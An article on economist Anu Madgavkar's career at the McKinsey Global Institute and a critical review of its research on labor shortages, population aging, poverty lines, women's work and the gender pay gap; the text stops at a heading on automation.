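# Anu Madgavkar: career and research at the McKinsey Global Institute

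## Career: from Indian banking to the McKinsey Global Institute

Anu Madgavkar is an Indian-trained economist and consultant who spent about fifteen years at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the business and economics research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. She led or co-wrote reports there on labor markets and skills, the economics of women's work, and how automation and AI may affect jobs. Before moving into research, she worked in finance and then advised banks. By June 2026, MGI had listed her among its alumni.

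### The institute and its reports

McKinsey founded MGI in 1990. Axios called it an "in-house think tank" in *What it would take to rebuild U.S. manufacturing might* (2026). The firm's partners pay for the research, and no business, government or other institution commissions it, as Manyika and Remes (2013) told a meeting of the G-24, a group of developing countries. *Making it in America* (Manyika, Pinkus and colleagues, 2017) repeats this and adds that leading economists, including Nobel laureates, advise MGI on its research.

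Under that rule, no client pays for a particular conclusion. MGI still has a looser tie to clients, because the people who run it also sell McKinsey's advice. According to the institute's staff page, *Our People*, the director who leads research on technology and AI also works with large financial institutions on their digital transformation. A report that finds big gains from retraining workers or redesigning jobs may be sound, but it also describes work that McKinsey offers to do.

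Teams write the institute's reports, which list contributors on the front. Some contributors work at the institute full time, and others are consultants from McKinsey's offices. *Making it in America* lists six people from four locations. Longer reports often include a technical appendix that gives the assumptions.

The assumptions are worth examining because many of MGI's best-known numbers are scenarios. A scenario is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. If a forecaster expects eleven million workers to change occupation and three million do, the forecast was wrong. A scenario with the same figure could still be valid if employers had adopted the technology more slowly than it specified.

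The 11 million figure comes from *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), an MGI report that does not list Madgavkar as an author. In its base case, automation cuts US demand for labor by the equivalent of roughly 36 million jobs over a decade, while growth elsewhere in the economy creates demand for more than 40 million. Even with that surplus, about 11 million people, or 7 percent of current employees, might need to change occupations. When the team varies the pace of adoption and its effect on demand, the figure ranges from 6 million to 16 million. In a footnote, Ramírez and colleagues describe the results as model outputs, "not measurements of observed change", but they also write that the United States is "likely to have more jobs available in 2035 than today", which reads as a forecast.

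Press coverage can make estimates sound more like predictions. In the Fortune article *McKinsey partner says up to 50% of work hours could be transformed*, Burleigh (2026) used "predicts" for an estimate of what Madgavkar had said "could" change.

### From finance to research

Madgavkar studied economics and statistics as an undergraduate at St. Xavier's College in Mumbai and earned her MBA at the Ahmedabad campus of the Indian Institute of Management. Her staff profile, McKinsey's *Anu Madgavkar*, lists no doctorate and gives no dates for her degrees or for the three jobs she held before McKinsey. If the profile lists those jobs from latest to earliest, as is usual, she began at ANZ Grindlays Bank in India, in treasury and markets, which manages a bank's funding and trades in financial markets. She then rated debt at ICRA, an Indian affiliate of the ratings agency Moody's, and finally worked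 in equity research, analyzing company shares, at Peregrine Capital in Asia. She spent "a few years" in these jobs, according to the host's summary of a podcast interview, Play to Potential's *Anu Madgavkar on Career Transitions and Future of Work* (2017).

She joined McKinsey as a consultant, probably in the early 2000s or a little before, and became a partner in Mumbai. *Anu Madgavkar*, a biography from the Conference Board, an American business research group, credits her with two decades at the firm and mentions an MGI report from February 2021, which is the basis for the estimated start date.

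Her clients were mostly banks. Her author page on VoxEU, an economics policy site, describes them without naming them: a top-tier global bank, a dominant state-owned Indian bank, a leading Indian universal bank (one that offers a full range of banking services), a capital markets group and an institution that financed infrastructure. She advised on organization and strategy in businesses including life insurance and retail brokerage. In these years she also led McKinsey's research on infrastructure finance in India and co-wrote *Building India* and a study of the Indian insurance market.

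Biographies differ on whether Madgavkar co-led McKinsey's Financial Institutions practice in India or in Asia. VoxEU, the World Economic Forum and Concordia, a convener of policy conferences, give India, while the Conference Board and Rice Business give Asia. McKinsey's own profile places her in Mumbai but names no region for the practice. The three-to-two majority for India is weak evidence, because sites like these often print whatever a speaker's office sends them. India is the more cautious reading and fits the clients that VoxEU describes. Asia could be a second, wider post or a looser description of the same one.

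In a Women's History Month interview (McKinsey's *Anu Madgavkar*, which shares its title with her staff profile), Madgavkar was asked for a career-defining moment. She cited the global financial crisis, when she was a partner serving clients and was attracted by an open position at MGI. She said the disruption had prompted her to think about what she wanted to do and "where I would find purpose and meaning".

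According to VoxEU, she arrived in 2011, about three years after the worst of the crisis. The two accounts are consistent if "the time of the global financial crisis" includes its aftermath. The interview is undated, but the list of her publications at the end includes two reports from February 2023, and she says in it that the decision defined "the next 10 years or more" of her working life. Counting back from 2023 puts the decision near 2011. According to the podcast summary, she changed tracks "through some experiments along the way", so the move may have been gradual. The infrastructure research looks like a plausible early experiment, although the host does not name any.

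At MGI she first led teams in India that worked on global and Indian questions. The earliest report on McKinsey's list of her publications is *The world at work* (2012), on the global workforce. Three studies of India appeared by the end of 2014, covering the internet, poverty and technology. *The power of parity* (2015) examined the economic value of gender equality. Her other projects were further from labor markets and covered digital identification, migration and fast-growing emerging economies.

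She later moved to McKinsey's New Jersey office, though no biography gives the date. Her VoxEU biography, which mentions MGI's November 2016 migration study, still describes her as leading teams in India, while her Conference Board biography, from 2021 or later, places her in New Jersey. Her subjects also changed. No title on McKinsey's list mentions India after 2020, and from 2022 onward every title about a single country concerns the United States.

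### Four co-authors

James Manyika led MGI for thirteen years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *James Manyika*, and directed its research on technology and the economy. He co-wrote *The world at work* and *The power of parity* with Madgavkar, and later *The new social contract in the 21st century* (2020), on how individuals had fared in rich economies. He has since left for Google and, as of August 2026, was President for Research, Labs, Technology & Society at Google and Alphabet, according to AI for Good's *James Manyika*.

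Sven Smit, who later chaired MGI, was another author of the social contract report (World Economic Forum, *Sven Smit*). He and Madgavkar both co-wrote *Agents, robots, and us*, a report on AI and skills (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025). Shubham Singhal had taken over as chair by early February 2026 (McKinsey Global Institute, *MGI's new chair Shubham Singhal on AI, productivity, and other key trends*, 2026). Smit is now a senior partner emeritus (McKinsey, *In an AI-driven world, the fastest learner will win*).

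Michael Chui, who studied technology and automation as an MGI partner, co-wrote *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023) and the 2025 report with Madgavkar. He was probably still with McKinsey in August 2026, when the firm's web page for the 2025 report still linked his name to a staff profile. MGI's staff page doesn't list him among its current researchers or its alumni.

Kweilin Ellingrud is the only one of the four whom MGI still lists as a leader. She is a director of the institute and a senior partner in Minneapolis. Her research on the future of work, gender equality and productivity overlaps heavily with Madgavkar's, and they co-wrote *The power of parity* and the 2023 report on generative AI.

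Because this work is joint, it is hard to credit any one person with a finding. *Agents, robots, and us* has seven authors, who are not listed alphabetically, and the byline doesn't say who built the model, chose the assumptions or wrote the text. Yee and colleagues present the report as a continuation of McKinsey's long-running research on automation, so some of the method may come from people not named on it. The research has also continued without some of the seven. María Jesús Ramírez and Diego Castresana are named on *Workforce in motion*, published ten months later, but Madgavkar is not.

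Her McKinsey profile also makes it hard to separate her work from that of her colleagues, because it lists more than ninety publications, from long reports to short opinion pieces, without naming any co-authors. It is fair to say that she led or co-wrote a report, but safer to credit the results to the team. Her remarks in interviews and on panels can be attributed to her directly.

### Status in 2026

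McKinsey Global Institute's *MGI leadership* listed Madgavkar as one of the institute's eleven leaders in June 2025. On May 21, 2026, Burleigh still described her as an MGI partner, in a report on a McKinsey-hosted panel about AI fluency, the ability to use and manage AI tools at work. MGI published *Ramping up manufacturing in America?* the same day (McKinsey, *US import exposure*), and a June newsletter from McKinsey names her as one of its eight authors. They calculate that US output of the goods most exposed to trade disruption would have to double, on average, to meet domestic demand.

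MGI's staff page, *Our People*, listed her under "Alumni" by June 9, and still did on November 25 and in early December. A July 10 copy of her McKinsey profile, from the firm's Brazilian site, still describes her as a partner in New Jersey, but old biographies often stay online after a job ends. The staff page is better evidence because MGI kept her under "Alumni" for six months while changing other entries.

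Others left too. Five of the eleven leaders listed in June 2025, including Smit, were no longer on the list a year later. Singhal became chair during the same period. The December version of the list also includes a new partner, Anna Kortis, who leads research on competitiveness and "human potential", the phrase McKinsey's profile uses for Madgavkar's field.

The alumni list alone does not show whether Madgavkar left McKinsey altogether or only the institute. Olivia White, a former MGI director on the same list, was on her way to an outside job. FCLTGlobal's *Olivia White* (2026) describes her as both a McKinsey senior partner and the chief executive-designate of FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing. Her case is weak evidence about Madgavkar's. In August 2026, Madgavkar's name had no link to a staff profile on McKinsey's page for the 2025 report, but this is weak evidence too, because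 Castresana's name had none either and he signed an MGI report the following month. Web and news searches in December 2026 turned up no later post for her.

The July copy of the profile also lists her outside the firm as a member of the Expert Council for AI at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and of the advisory board of Rocket Learning, a technology nonprofit that works on early childhood education in India. The job title on that profile seems to be out of date, so these entries may be as well. VoxEU's biography lists a seat on an economic council of the Confederation of Indian Industry, and the World Economic Forum's lists one on the Conference Board's labor-market advisory committee, but neither page shows when she held them.

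## Research on labor supply, skills and aging populations

Much of Madgavkar's work at MGI concerned whether employers would find enough workers with the skills they wanted. In 2012 she and her co-authors expected too many workers with little schooling and too few graduates. In 2024 she wrote about shortages of builders, kitchen staff and nursing assistants in rich countries, and in 2025 about how aging populations would slow income growth.

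### The skills gap projected for 2020

*The world at work*, the June 2012 report, estimated the shortage or surplus of workers at each level of education in 2020 as the difference between projected supply and demand. The team projected supply from trends in population, schooling and labor force participation, which is the share of working-age people who have a job or are looking for one. They projected employers' demand separately, from expected economic growth and the mix of skills in each part of the economy.

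Under this projection, the world would be short 38 million to 40 million college-educated workers in 2020, about 13 percent of what employers would need. Developing countries would also lack 45 million workers with secondary schooling. There would be 90 million to 95 million more low-skilled workers than jobs for them, with "low-skilled" meaning without college training in rich countries and without secondary schooling in poorer ones.

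A small error in this calculation can greatly change the estimated shortage. If the shortage of 40 million graduates is 13 percent of demand, total demand is about 300 million. Overestimating demand by 5 percent would then account for 15 million of the missing graduates, more than a third of the total.

The pandemic makes 2020 a poor year for checking the projection. Data up to 2023 offer a fairer test, at least for rich countries, and they don't fit the predicted surplus well. In *Help wanted*, Madgavkar, White and colleagues (2024) found that average unemployment in eight large rich economies had halved, from 8 percent in 2010 to 4 percent in 2023. They also found that in the United States, vacancies for jobs that use physical and manual skills had grown more since 2015 than vacancies for any other broad type of skill. Pay there had risen fastest in the lower-paid half of occupations. If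 there had been a surplus of millions of low-skilled workers, employers should have had little trouble filling those jobs and little reason to raise pay. The match with the 2012 categories is loose, because some people who do manual work have degrees, but the team itself called the growing demand for manual skills unexpected.

There is more evidence for the predicted shortage of graduates. Software and other technology jobs had been the hardest to fill in the United States since 2015. Across the rich countries, though, vacancy rates in finance and information rose by less than one percentage point between 2010 and 2023, while those in healthcare, hospitality and construction rose by more than two. Healthcare employs many graduates, so the sector figures don't show whether graduates were in short supply.

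Conditions in poorer countries look closer to the projection. In *Dependency and depopulation?*, Madgavkar, Canal Noguer and colleagues (2025) describe persistent unemployment, underemployment and informal work there, and put informal employment in Sub-Saharan Africa at 90 percent in 2018. This is consistent with a surplus of low-skilled labor, but it doesn't show that the surplus was as large as the 2012 team expected. They also report that young Indians have been staying in school longer, which means fewer workers today and a more educated workforce later.

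The larger problem with subtracting supply from demand is that both change. When employers can't find workers, they raise wages, train people or buy machines, and each of these narrows the gap. For example, according to McKinsey, the American leisure and hospitality sector raised wages by an average of 29 percent between mid-2019 and mid-2023 and automated more of its work. Output per worker rose, and the vacancy rate fell from 11 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in 2023. A projection of the 2021 shortage would have missed most of this. Madgavkar made a similar point about tight labor markets in Axios' *Labor shortages are the new normal* (2024): "this ultimately forces businesses to focus on productivity to sustain higher wage costs."

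A projected gap is therefore much more reliable as a measure of pressure on wages, schools and investment than as a count of people who will be out of work or jobs that will go unfilled.

### Tight labor markets

By 2024 Madgavkar and her colleagues were studying a general shortage of workers. *Help wanted* covers 30 advanced economies in Asia, Europe and North America, and focuses on the eight largest: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada and Australia. It measures how "tight" a labor market is by the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people. A ratio above one means there are more open jobs than people looking for them.

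Between 2010 and 2023 this ratio rose more than fourfold on average, and nearly sevenfold in the United States. Seven countries had more vacancies than unemployed people: the Czech Republic, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United States. France and Italy still had plenty of spare workers, although their labor markets had tightened too.

The trend looks steeper because it starts in 2010, when rich countries were just emerging from the financial crisis, with many people out of work and few firms hiring. Their labor markets took 8.2 years on average to become as tight as they had been before the crisis. Vacancy counts can also overstate demand, since online job advertisements cost little to post and leave up. Madgavkar and colleagues acknowledged this and checked their result against unemployment alone. In 26 of the 30 countries, unemployment in 2023 was below its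 median since 2000, so labor markets were tight even if some advertisements did not reflect real openings.

They also calculated that the eight large economies had a surplus of about 24 million workers in 2010, with 30.4 million unemployed people and 5.9 million vacancies. By 2023 the surplus had fallen to about 1 million, because the labor force had grown by some 33 million while employers' demand had grown by 57 million.

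The team estimated that output in 2023 would have been 0.5 to 1.5 percent higher if employers had filled their excess vacancies. They measured the excess in each sector by comparing its 2023 vacancy rate with two benchmarks, its 2019 rate and its median rate for 2010 to 2019. They assumed that each additional worker would produce as much as the sector's average worker. The loss was $874 to $1,304 per person in the United States and $142 to $210 in France, depending on the benchmark. The estimate excludes Japan because the data were not available.

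This estimate is probably too high. According to the chart's own note, the next worker a firm hires may produce less than the average one. The estimate also holds only if the new workers were not already producing something elsewhere. If a hotel fills a vacancy by hiring a waiter from the café next door, the café then has a vacancy.

Job markets have since loosened. They were already less tight than at their 2022 peak when *Help wanted* appeared, and the US ratio fell from 1.4 vacancies per unemployed person at the end of 2023 to 1.2 in April 2024. By the summer of 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly one opening per unemployed person. That is still much tighter than in 2010, but the decline fits poorly with the article's statement that the tightening trend "is set to continue."

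The longer-term argument depends more on aging than on hiring conditions. If people of each age keep working at 2023 rates, the labor force may shrink by 2030 in France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Even if participation keeps rising as it has since 2010, the labor force won't grow in Germany, Italy or Japan. Both scenarios assume that no recession cuts the demand for workers.

### The arithmetic of aging

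*Dependency and depopulation?* extends the argument to 2050. Its main calculation is a piece of accounting, which in simplified form looks like this:

Income per person = output per hour × hours per worker × employed share of working-age people × working-age share of the population

Income here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Because the equation is true by definition, it can be used to work out what follows when one of the four numbers changes, but not to explain why that number changed.

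In a hypothetical country, an hour of work produces $40, the average worker puts in 1,700 hours a year, 75 percent of working-age people have jobs and 65 percent of the population is of working age. Multiplying these gives an income of $33,150 per person. If the working-age share falls to 58 percent and nothing else changes, income falls about 11 percent, to $29,580. To make up the loss, output per hour would have to rise about 12 percent, to nearly $45. The percentage rise is larger than the percentage fall because income has to recover from a lower base.

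The real figures are close to these. In the "first wave" of aging regions (the advanced economies and China), people aged 15 to 64 make up 67 percent of the population. The United Nations projects that this share will fall to 59 percent by 2050. By the simple equation, that would leave income per person about 12 percent lower than it would otherwise be, a loss of a little under half a percent a year.

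Madgavkar and colleagues used a finer measure than a cutoff at age 65. They took the average hours worked by people in each age group, including those who don't work, and held these averages at 2023 levels as the population aged. For example, Germans between 25 and 54 average 25 hours a week, and those over 65 average two. By this measure, the drag on growth from aging is about 0.4 percent a year in every first-wave region except North America, where it is smaller. In Spain it is 0.8 percent. In Western Europe, the lost growth adds up to an average of $10,000 per person by 2050.

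The team then asked what it would take to keep incomes growing as fast as they did between 1997 and 2023. Germany's grew by 1.1 percent a year, with 0.9 percentage points coming from rising productivity. Aging will subtract 0.4 points, which leaves a gap of 0.6 points a year. To close it through longer hours alone, each worker would have to work about five more hours a week. To close it through employment among people aged 50 to 79, their participation would have to rise from 45 to 63 percent. Men aged 20 to 49 couldn't close it even if all of them joined the labor force, because 90 percent already have. Germany could instead add half an hour of work per person per week and raise productivity growth to 1.4 percent a year, but that is twice its productivity growth over the past decade.

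Spain has a harder task, partly because it has already used one of its best remedies, bringing more women into the workforce. Participation among working-age women rose from 60 to 81 percent in 25 years and can't rise by that much again.

The report's "senior gap" is the difference between what people over 65 consume and what they earn from work. In Western Europe, this gap equaled 33 percent of all labor income in 2023, and it would reach 46 percent by 2050 if nothing changed except aging. Taxes on workers now cover much of the gap through public pensions and healthcare, and savings cover part of the rest.

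The authors recommend a combination of higher productivity, longer working lives, more immigration and, eventually, more births. They see automation and AI as one source of productivity, and childcare, eldercare and flexible hours as ways to bring more people into work. Immigration helps quickly, but it would have to be large. Britain, for example, would need about 185,000 more migrants a year than its historical average of 270,000, assuming that they work at the same rate as earlier arrivals. Higher fertility would do almost nothing for growth by 2050, since a child born now will barely have started work by then. It also may not be achievable, because no country whose fertility rate has ever dropped below 1.9 children per woman is above the replacement rate of 2.1 today.

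Poorer countries are at an earlier stage of population aging. A growing share of working-age people added 0.7 percent a year to Indian incomes between 1997 and 2023, but Madgavkar and colleagues expect this to fall to 0.2 percent by 2050. In Sub-Saharan Africa, this effect should more than double, to 0.7 percent, if the region's 650 million additional working-age people find productive jobs.

These findings assume that other things stay equal, and the authors say that their findings on growth "are not projections." Other conditions have changed in the past. In Japan, which has the oldest population of the large economies, labor force participation among people aged 50 to 65 has risen from 73 to 84 percent since 1997. A shortage of workers may also push firms to automate, as American hotels did, but the authors also raise the opposite possibility, that a shrinking population will invest less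 and have fewer new ideas.

In *The Wealth of Working Nations* (2023), which the MGI report cites, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Gustavo Ventura and Wen Yao give a less gloomy account of Japan by dividing output by the number of working-age adults instead of the whole population. Japan's output per working-age adult grew slightly faster than that of the United States between 1998 and 2019, although its output per person grew much more slowly. Japan's slow growth was therefore largely due to the number of people of working age. This agrees with MGI's accounting but makes its target of matching past growth per person look less natural, since a country can miss that target without its economy working any worse. Someone still has to bear the shortfall, however, because retired people consume too, and income per person is the more useful number for judging whether a pension system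 is affordable.

### Poverty and the empowerment line

Madgavkar also worked on how much income people need. With Gupta, Sankhe and colleagues (2014), in *India's path from poverty to empowerment*, she helped set a standard for India based on the cost of eight basic needs: food, energy, housing, drinking water, sanitation, healthcare, education and social security. In 2012, 56 percent of Indians, or about 680 million people, fell below it, according to *Empowerment Line based poverty stands at 56% in India* (2014), compared with 270 million below the official poverty line. Madgavkar, Smit and colleagues (2023), in *From poverty to empowerment*, applied the idea worldwide, using an "empowerment line" of about $12 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. It covers similar essentials and, as Project Syndicate's *Subsistence is not enough* explains, enough saving to get through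 an emergency. McKinsey's *From poverty to empowerment* puts about 4.7 billion people, some 60 percent of the world, below this line. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $2.15 a day at the time, was the median of the national poverty lines of more than two dozen of the poorest countries, according to DesPardes' *What is Economic Inclusion?*. It therefore reflects what very poor countries regard as poverty, whereas MGI's line rests on a judgment about what a decent life costs. The number of people counted as poor depends largely on that judgment. An article on GlobalDev, a development research blog, proposes an upper poverty line of $21.50 a day, to be used alongside the existing ones.

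## Research on women's work and pay

In her research on aging, Madgavkar treated more paid work by women as one way to offset a shrinking workforce. Ten years earlier, she had helped estimate how much it would add to the world economy. *The power of parity*, which MGI published in September 2015, estimated that faster progress toward gender equality could add $12 trillion to annual world output by 2025, a figure that has often been repeated. In later studies, she examined how automation might change women's jobs and why American women fall behind men in pay as their careers go on.

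### The $12 trillion scenario

The 2015 report covers 95 countries. Its gender parity score rates how close women are to equality with men on 15 indicators. Some concern work, such as labor force participation, leadership positions and unpaid care. Others cover education, maternal health, access to banking and the internet, legal protection, seats in politics, and violence. A score of 1 means parity. North America and Oceania together scored 0.74, and South Asia without India scored 0.44. The score is only a rough ranking because every indicator has the same weight, so a good result on internet access can offset a bad one on maternal deaths.

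The output estimate does not use the score. The report links the two through a correlation, since almost no country had high equality in society and low equality at work. That could mean social change helps women into better jobs, but it could also mean better jobs for women lead to social change.

The output estimate is based on three possible changes: more women taking paid jobs, women with jobs working longer hours, and more women working in sectors where each worker produces more, for example by leaving farming for manufacturing. The team applied these changes to two scenarios and compared each with a business-as-usual projection for 2025.

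In the "full potential" scenario, women take part in the economy exactly as men do, and world output is $28 trillion, or 26 percent, higher. Women's higher labor-force participation accounts for 54 percent of that gain, and changes in their working hours and in the sectors they work in account for 23 percent each.

The $12 trillion figure comes from the more modest scenario, in which each country narrows its gender gaps as fast as the fastest-improving country in its region has. McKinsey Global Institute's *Realizing gender equality's $12 trillion economic opportunity*, a 2016 follow-up, equates this to about 11 percent above business as usual. Because the scenario matches only the rate of improvement, a country that starts far behind would still be behind in 2025.

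A hypothetical economy shows how women's participation in work affects output. It has 100 men and 100 women of working age, and 80 of the men and 50 of the women have jobs. Each worker produces one unit, so total output is 130 units. If women's employment rises to 60, output rises to 140 units, a gain of 7.7 percent. If it rises to 80, the same as men's, output reaches 160 units, a gain of 23.1 percent. Both gains come entirely from having more workers, because output per worker stays the same.

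### Care, demand and investment

Such a calculation can also miss the loss of unpaid care. Suppose the ten women in the example who take jobs used to look after children and elderly parents, and it takes four paid carers to replace them. GDP rises by ten units, but four of those are care that families already had and GDP did not count. The real gain is six units, or 4.6 percent of the original output. *The power of parity* discusses unpaid care at length and values women's share of it at roughly $10 trillion a year, but it does not subtract any lost care from the $12 trillion.

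Demand for labor matters as much. If employers in the invented economy have work for only four of the ten women, output rises by 3.1 percent. Madgavkar and her co-authors called their approach supply-side and wrote that countries would also need policies to create jobs. The shortage of jobs was serious in rich countries in the years after the financial crisis, but their surplus of workers had almost gone by 2023. It is now a bigger problem in poorer countries, where formal paid work is scarce.

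New workers also need equipment, buildings and transport. By a common rule of thumb in economics, 1 percent more labor raises output by only about two-thirds of a percent if the stock of capital stays fixed. Under that rule, the gains in the example shrink from 7.7 to about 5 percent and from 23.1 to about 15 percent. Investment would catch up over time. The 2016 follow-up estimated the extra spending needed on services such as education, family planning and childcare at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion a year by 2025. That is well below $12 trillion, but governments would have to spend much of it before the gains arrived.

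The report's larger estimate assumed full parity by 2025, which it described as unlikely because the barriers would not disappear in ten years and because whether to work is a personal choice. The $12 trillion estimate also required a great deal to change, but most retellings left out that caveat.

### What happened by 2025

The report put women's share of world output at 37 percent. If participation supplied the same share of the gain in the smaller scenario as in the larger one, it had to add about 6 percent to world output. That would take roughly 16 percent more working women than under business as usual. According to UN Women, 62.8 percent of women aged 25 to 54 were in the labor force in 2015. Even if business as usual had meant no change in that rate, the scenario would have needed a rate of about 73 percent. This calculation is crude, since a new worker in a rich country adds more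 to world output than one in a poor country, but the rate was still far below that level in 2024, at 64.5 percent.

The gap between men and women in that age group narrowed from 29.9 to 27.7 percentage points over the same nine years. Among all women aged 15 and over, participation was 48.9 percent in 2025, according to World Bank data in World Report Now's *Women's participation by country*. An International Labour Organization (ILO) brief reported by the National Record found that 46.4 percent of working-age women had jobs in 2024, compared with 69.5 percent of men. That gap had shrunk by only four percentage points since 1991, and at that rate it would take almost two centuries to close.

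In January 2026 the ILO reported that progress had stalled. According to UN News (2026), the ILO found that women were "around 24 per cent less likely" than men to participate. This probably means 24 percentage points, because in the 2024 employment figures women were a third less likely than men to have a job.

So the world did not meet the scenario's condition, at least on participation. Because the $12 trillion depended on that condition and was not a forecast, output in 2025 can't show whether the figure was right.

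Some countries moved quickly. Saudi Arabia changed its laws and reduced care-related barriers, and women's participation rose from 17.0 percent in 2017 to 35.4 percent in late 2024, according to UN Women. India's experience fits the model less well. Women's participation has also risen there, but largely through unpaid family work that is unlikely to show up in GDP, according to *World Employment and Social Outlook*, the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the ILO's 2025 report on employment trends. Multiplying additional workers by average output would therefore count growth in India that may not exist.

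Care seems to be the largest obstacle. UN Women reports that 66 percent of women aged 25 to 54 who were outside the labor force in 2023, or 379 million, gave caregiving as their main reason. The scenario would move these women into paid jobs, so it matters that it makes no subtraction for unpaid care.

### Automation and changes of occupation

Four years after the parity report, Madgavkar, Manyika and colleagues published *The future of women at work* (2019), which shifted the focus from how many women worked to which jobs they would do. They studied Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, China, India, Mexico and South Africa. They estimated that between 40 million and 160 million women might have to change occupation by 2030 because of automation, or 7 to 24 percent of women workers according to Consulting.us' *Automation holds opportunities and risks for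 women workers* (2019).

The web page for McKinsey Global Institute's *The future of women at work* uses the word "globally" for its range of 40 million to 160 million women, but the range probably covers only the ten countries. These figures are given as 7 and 24 percent of working women, which implies a total of around 600 million. That total fits the ten countries much better than the whole world. The ten have about half the world's population, so a true global number could be far higher.

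The top of the range is four times the bottom, mostly because the team did not know how fast employers would adopt automation. The range is too wide for planning a training budget and is mainly useful for showing that even slow automation would require tens of millions of women to change jobs, often to ones that demand more skill.

According to the report, workers need skills, mobility and access to technology to make such a move. Women have less of each on average. Mekala Krishnan, a co-author, told Devex that these were "the very things that many women don't have". Mobility includes the freedom to change employer, take a job in another city or spend evenings on a course, all of which are harder for someone caring for children. The greater danger, then, is that women who lose jobs will find it harder to move into the new ones, rather than that machines will take more jobs from women than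 from men. The 2019 estimate predates generative AI, which may add to the pressure, since UN Women finds that a larger share of women's jobs than of men's is exposed to it.

### Putting a value on experience

*Human capital at work* (Schaninger, Smit and colleagues, 2022), an MGI report that Madgavkar co-wrote, used the job histories of four million people in Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States to study how people move between jobs. Human capital means the knowledge, skills and experience that make a person productive at work. It has no market price, so the team used lifetime earnings as a stand-in for its value, as Wladawsky-Berger (2022) explains in a summary of the report.

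In simplified form, the method splits those earnings in two. One part is what people would have earned if their pay had stayed at its starting level, which represents the skills they brought from school or university. The method attributes the rest to experience. For example, someone who starts on $30,000 and averages $55,000 over 40 years earns $2.2 million in total. Starting pay accounts for $1.2 million of that, and experience for the other $1 million, or 45 percent.

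According to McKinsey's *A worker's worth*, the actual average was almost half, and in India it was nearly 60 percent. The people who advanced the most tended to change roles often and to take jobs that required many new skills. Madgavkar concluded from this that people who start without qualifications "can make up ground by accumulating skills", as she told Pradhan.

That may be true, but the split credits too much to experience. A medical degree, for instance, raises a doctor's pay mainly in the years after the first job, and this method would count most of that gain as experience. Pay also rises with seniority, with bargaining, and when a manager chooses one person over another for promotion, none of which necessarily reflects learning. This ambiguity matters more when the method is used to compare men with women, who may not be paid the same for learning the same things.

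### The pay gap among American professionals

Madgavkar and her colleagues made that comparison in McKinsey Global Institute's *Tough trade-offs* (2025). They followed some 86,000 Americans through online career histories with the names removed. The team acknowledged that its sample leans toward people in white-collar, well-paid jobs, who are more likely to post their careers online.

Ten years into their careers, the men in the sample earned $104,000 on average and the women $76,000, a gap of 27 percent. The usual American figure is smaller, at 16 cents on the dollar according to Madgavkar and Smit's Fortune article *The gender pay gap is real* (2025), but it covers only full-time workers, while the MGI study includes part-timers.

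The study attributes about 21 of the 27 percentage points to differences in work experience and labels the other six "residual factors". A third of the experience portion comes from differences in time worked. Women worked 37.8 hours a week, compared with 40.6 for men, and spent 509 days on breaks between jobs, compared with 359. By the study's measure, women gained 8.6 years of experience for every ten that men gained.

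The other two-thirds comes from the kinds of jobs people moved into. Men and women changed roles equally often, about 2.6 times in ten years, and each new role required a similar share of new skills. But among people who began in the second-highest fifth of occupations by pay, 47 percent of the men had reached the top fifth after ten years, compared with 34 percent of the women. In nursing, where most workers are women, 41 percent of men advanced to better-paid occupations, compared with 20 percent of women.

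The study also found that women are less likely to move into occupations that MGI expects to grow. If current patterns continue, 76 percent of working men and 64 percent of working women will be in such occupations by 2030. This supports the concern in the 2019 report that women could find it harder than men to adapt to automation, although both depend on MGI's own projections of which jobs will grow.

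### Choice or constraint

In Fortune, Madgavkar and Smit asked whether the pay gap was proof of continuing discrimination at work and answered, "Not so much". They attributed the gap largely to decisions by millions of people, who weigh pay against other things they want from a job. Women, they wrote, consistently chose roles that were more flexible and less competitive but paid less. They concluded that employers should offer more internal moves, training and coaching so that women would work more and advance further.

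The data can't support that answer on discrimination. The study measures where people went but does not record which jobs they applied for, which offers they received or who turned them down. A man and a woman might start in the same job on $60,000. After five years, their employer might promote him to a $90,000 post and pass her over because she is a woman. If she earns a third less than he does at year ten, a calculation like MGI's would attribute the whole gap to career paths and none of it to residual factors, even though discrimination caused all of it.

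*Tough trade-offs* is more careful than the Fortune article. Its authors write that they "do not directly investigate the reasons" men's and women's careers diverge, and they mention that some opportunities may be closed to some workers and that care duties may limit choices. Even in Fortune, Madgavkar and Smit concede that motives are "exceedingly difficult to discern from the data", which is hard to reconcile with "Not so much" a few lines earlier.

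The "experience" label includes some differences that experience cannot have produced. Just over half of the men in the sample started work in the best-paid fifth of occupations, compared with 35 percent of the women. Madgavkar and Smit count this difference among the career dynamics behind the gap, but it existed from the first day of work. Choice of degree, advice at school and bias in hiring could all have contributed.

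MGI's own results also show signs of constraint. The difference in how often men and women take a break between roles is widest at age 37, when many people have young children. About a tenth of the companies had strong finances and smaller pay gaps, even after the team adjusted for industry. If the employer makes that much difference, the gap can't depend only on what women want. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ambitious women may seek out those companies.

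In a separate survey by McKinsey and the women's organization LeanIn, women in corporate America reported less interest in promotion than men in 2025, but the difference disappeared among those who had the same career support, according to Inclusion Geeks' *Women in the Workplace 2025 Meets the World Inequality Report 2026*. Here too the cause could run the other way, if managers give more support to women who already want to advance. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a preference for less competitive work is fixed before women start working for their employers.

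The distinction affects what employers should do. A lead author of the pay-gap study told HR Brew (2025) that companies should be open with workers about how career decisions may affect their pay. That would help a woman who doesn't know how much pay she will lose by moving sideways. It would do little for one whose manager has already passed her over, or who can't find childcare. The career histories don't show how many women are in each situation.

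## Research and public views on automation and AI

Madgavkar's 2019 estimate of how many women might have to change occupation came from a method that MGI has used, with revisions, for years. MGI also used it for later figures on the pandemic, generative AI and AI agents. The method starts with what people do at work rather than their job titles, because machines usually take over part of a job before taking over all of it.

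### From activities to jobs

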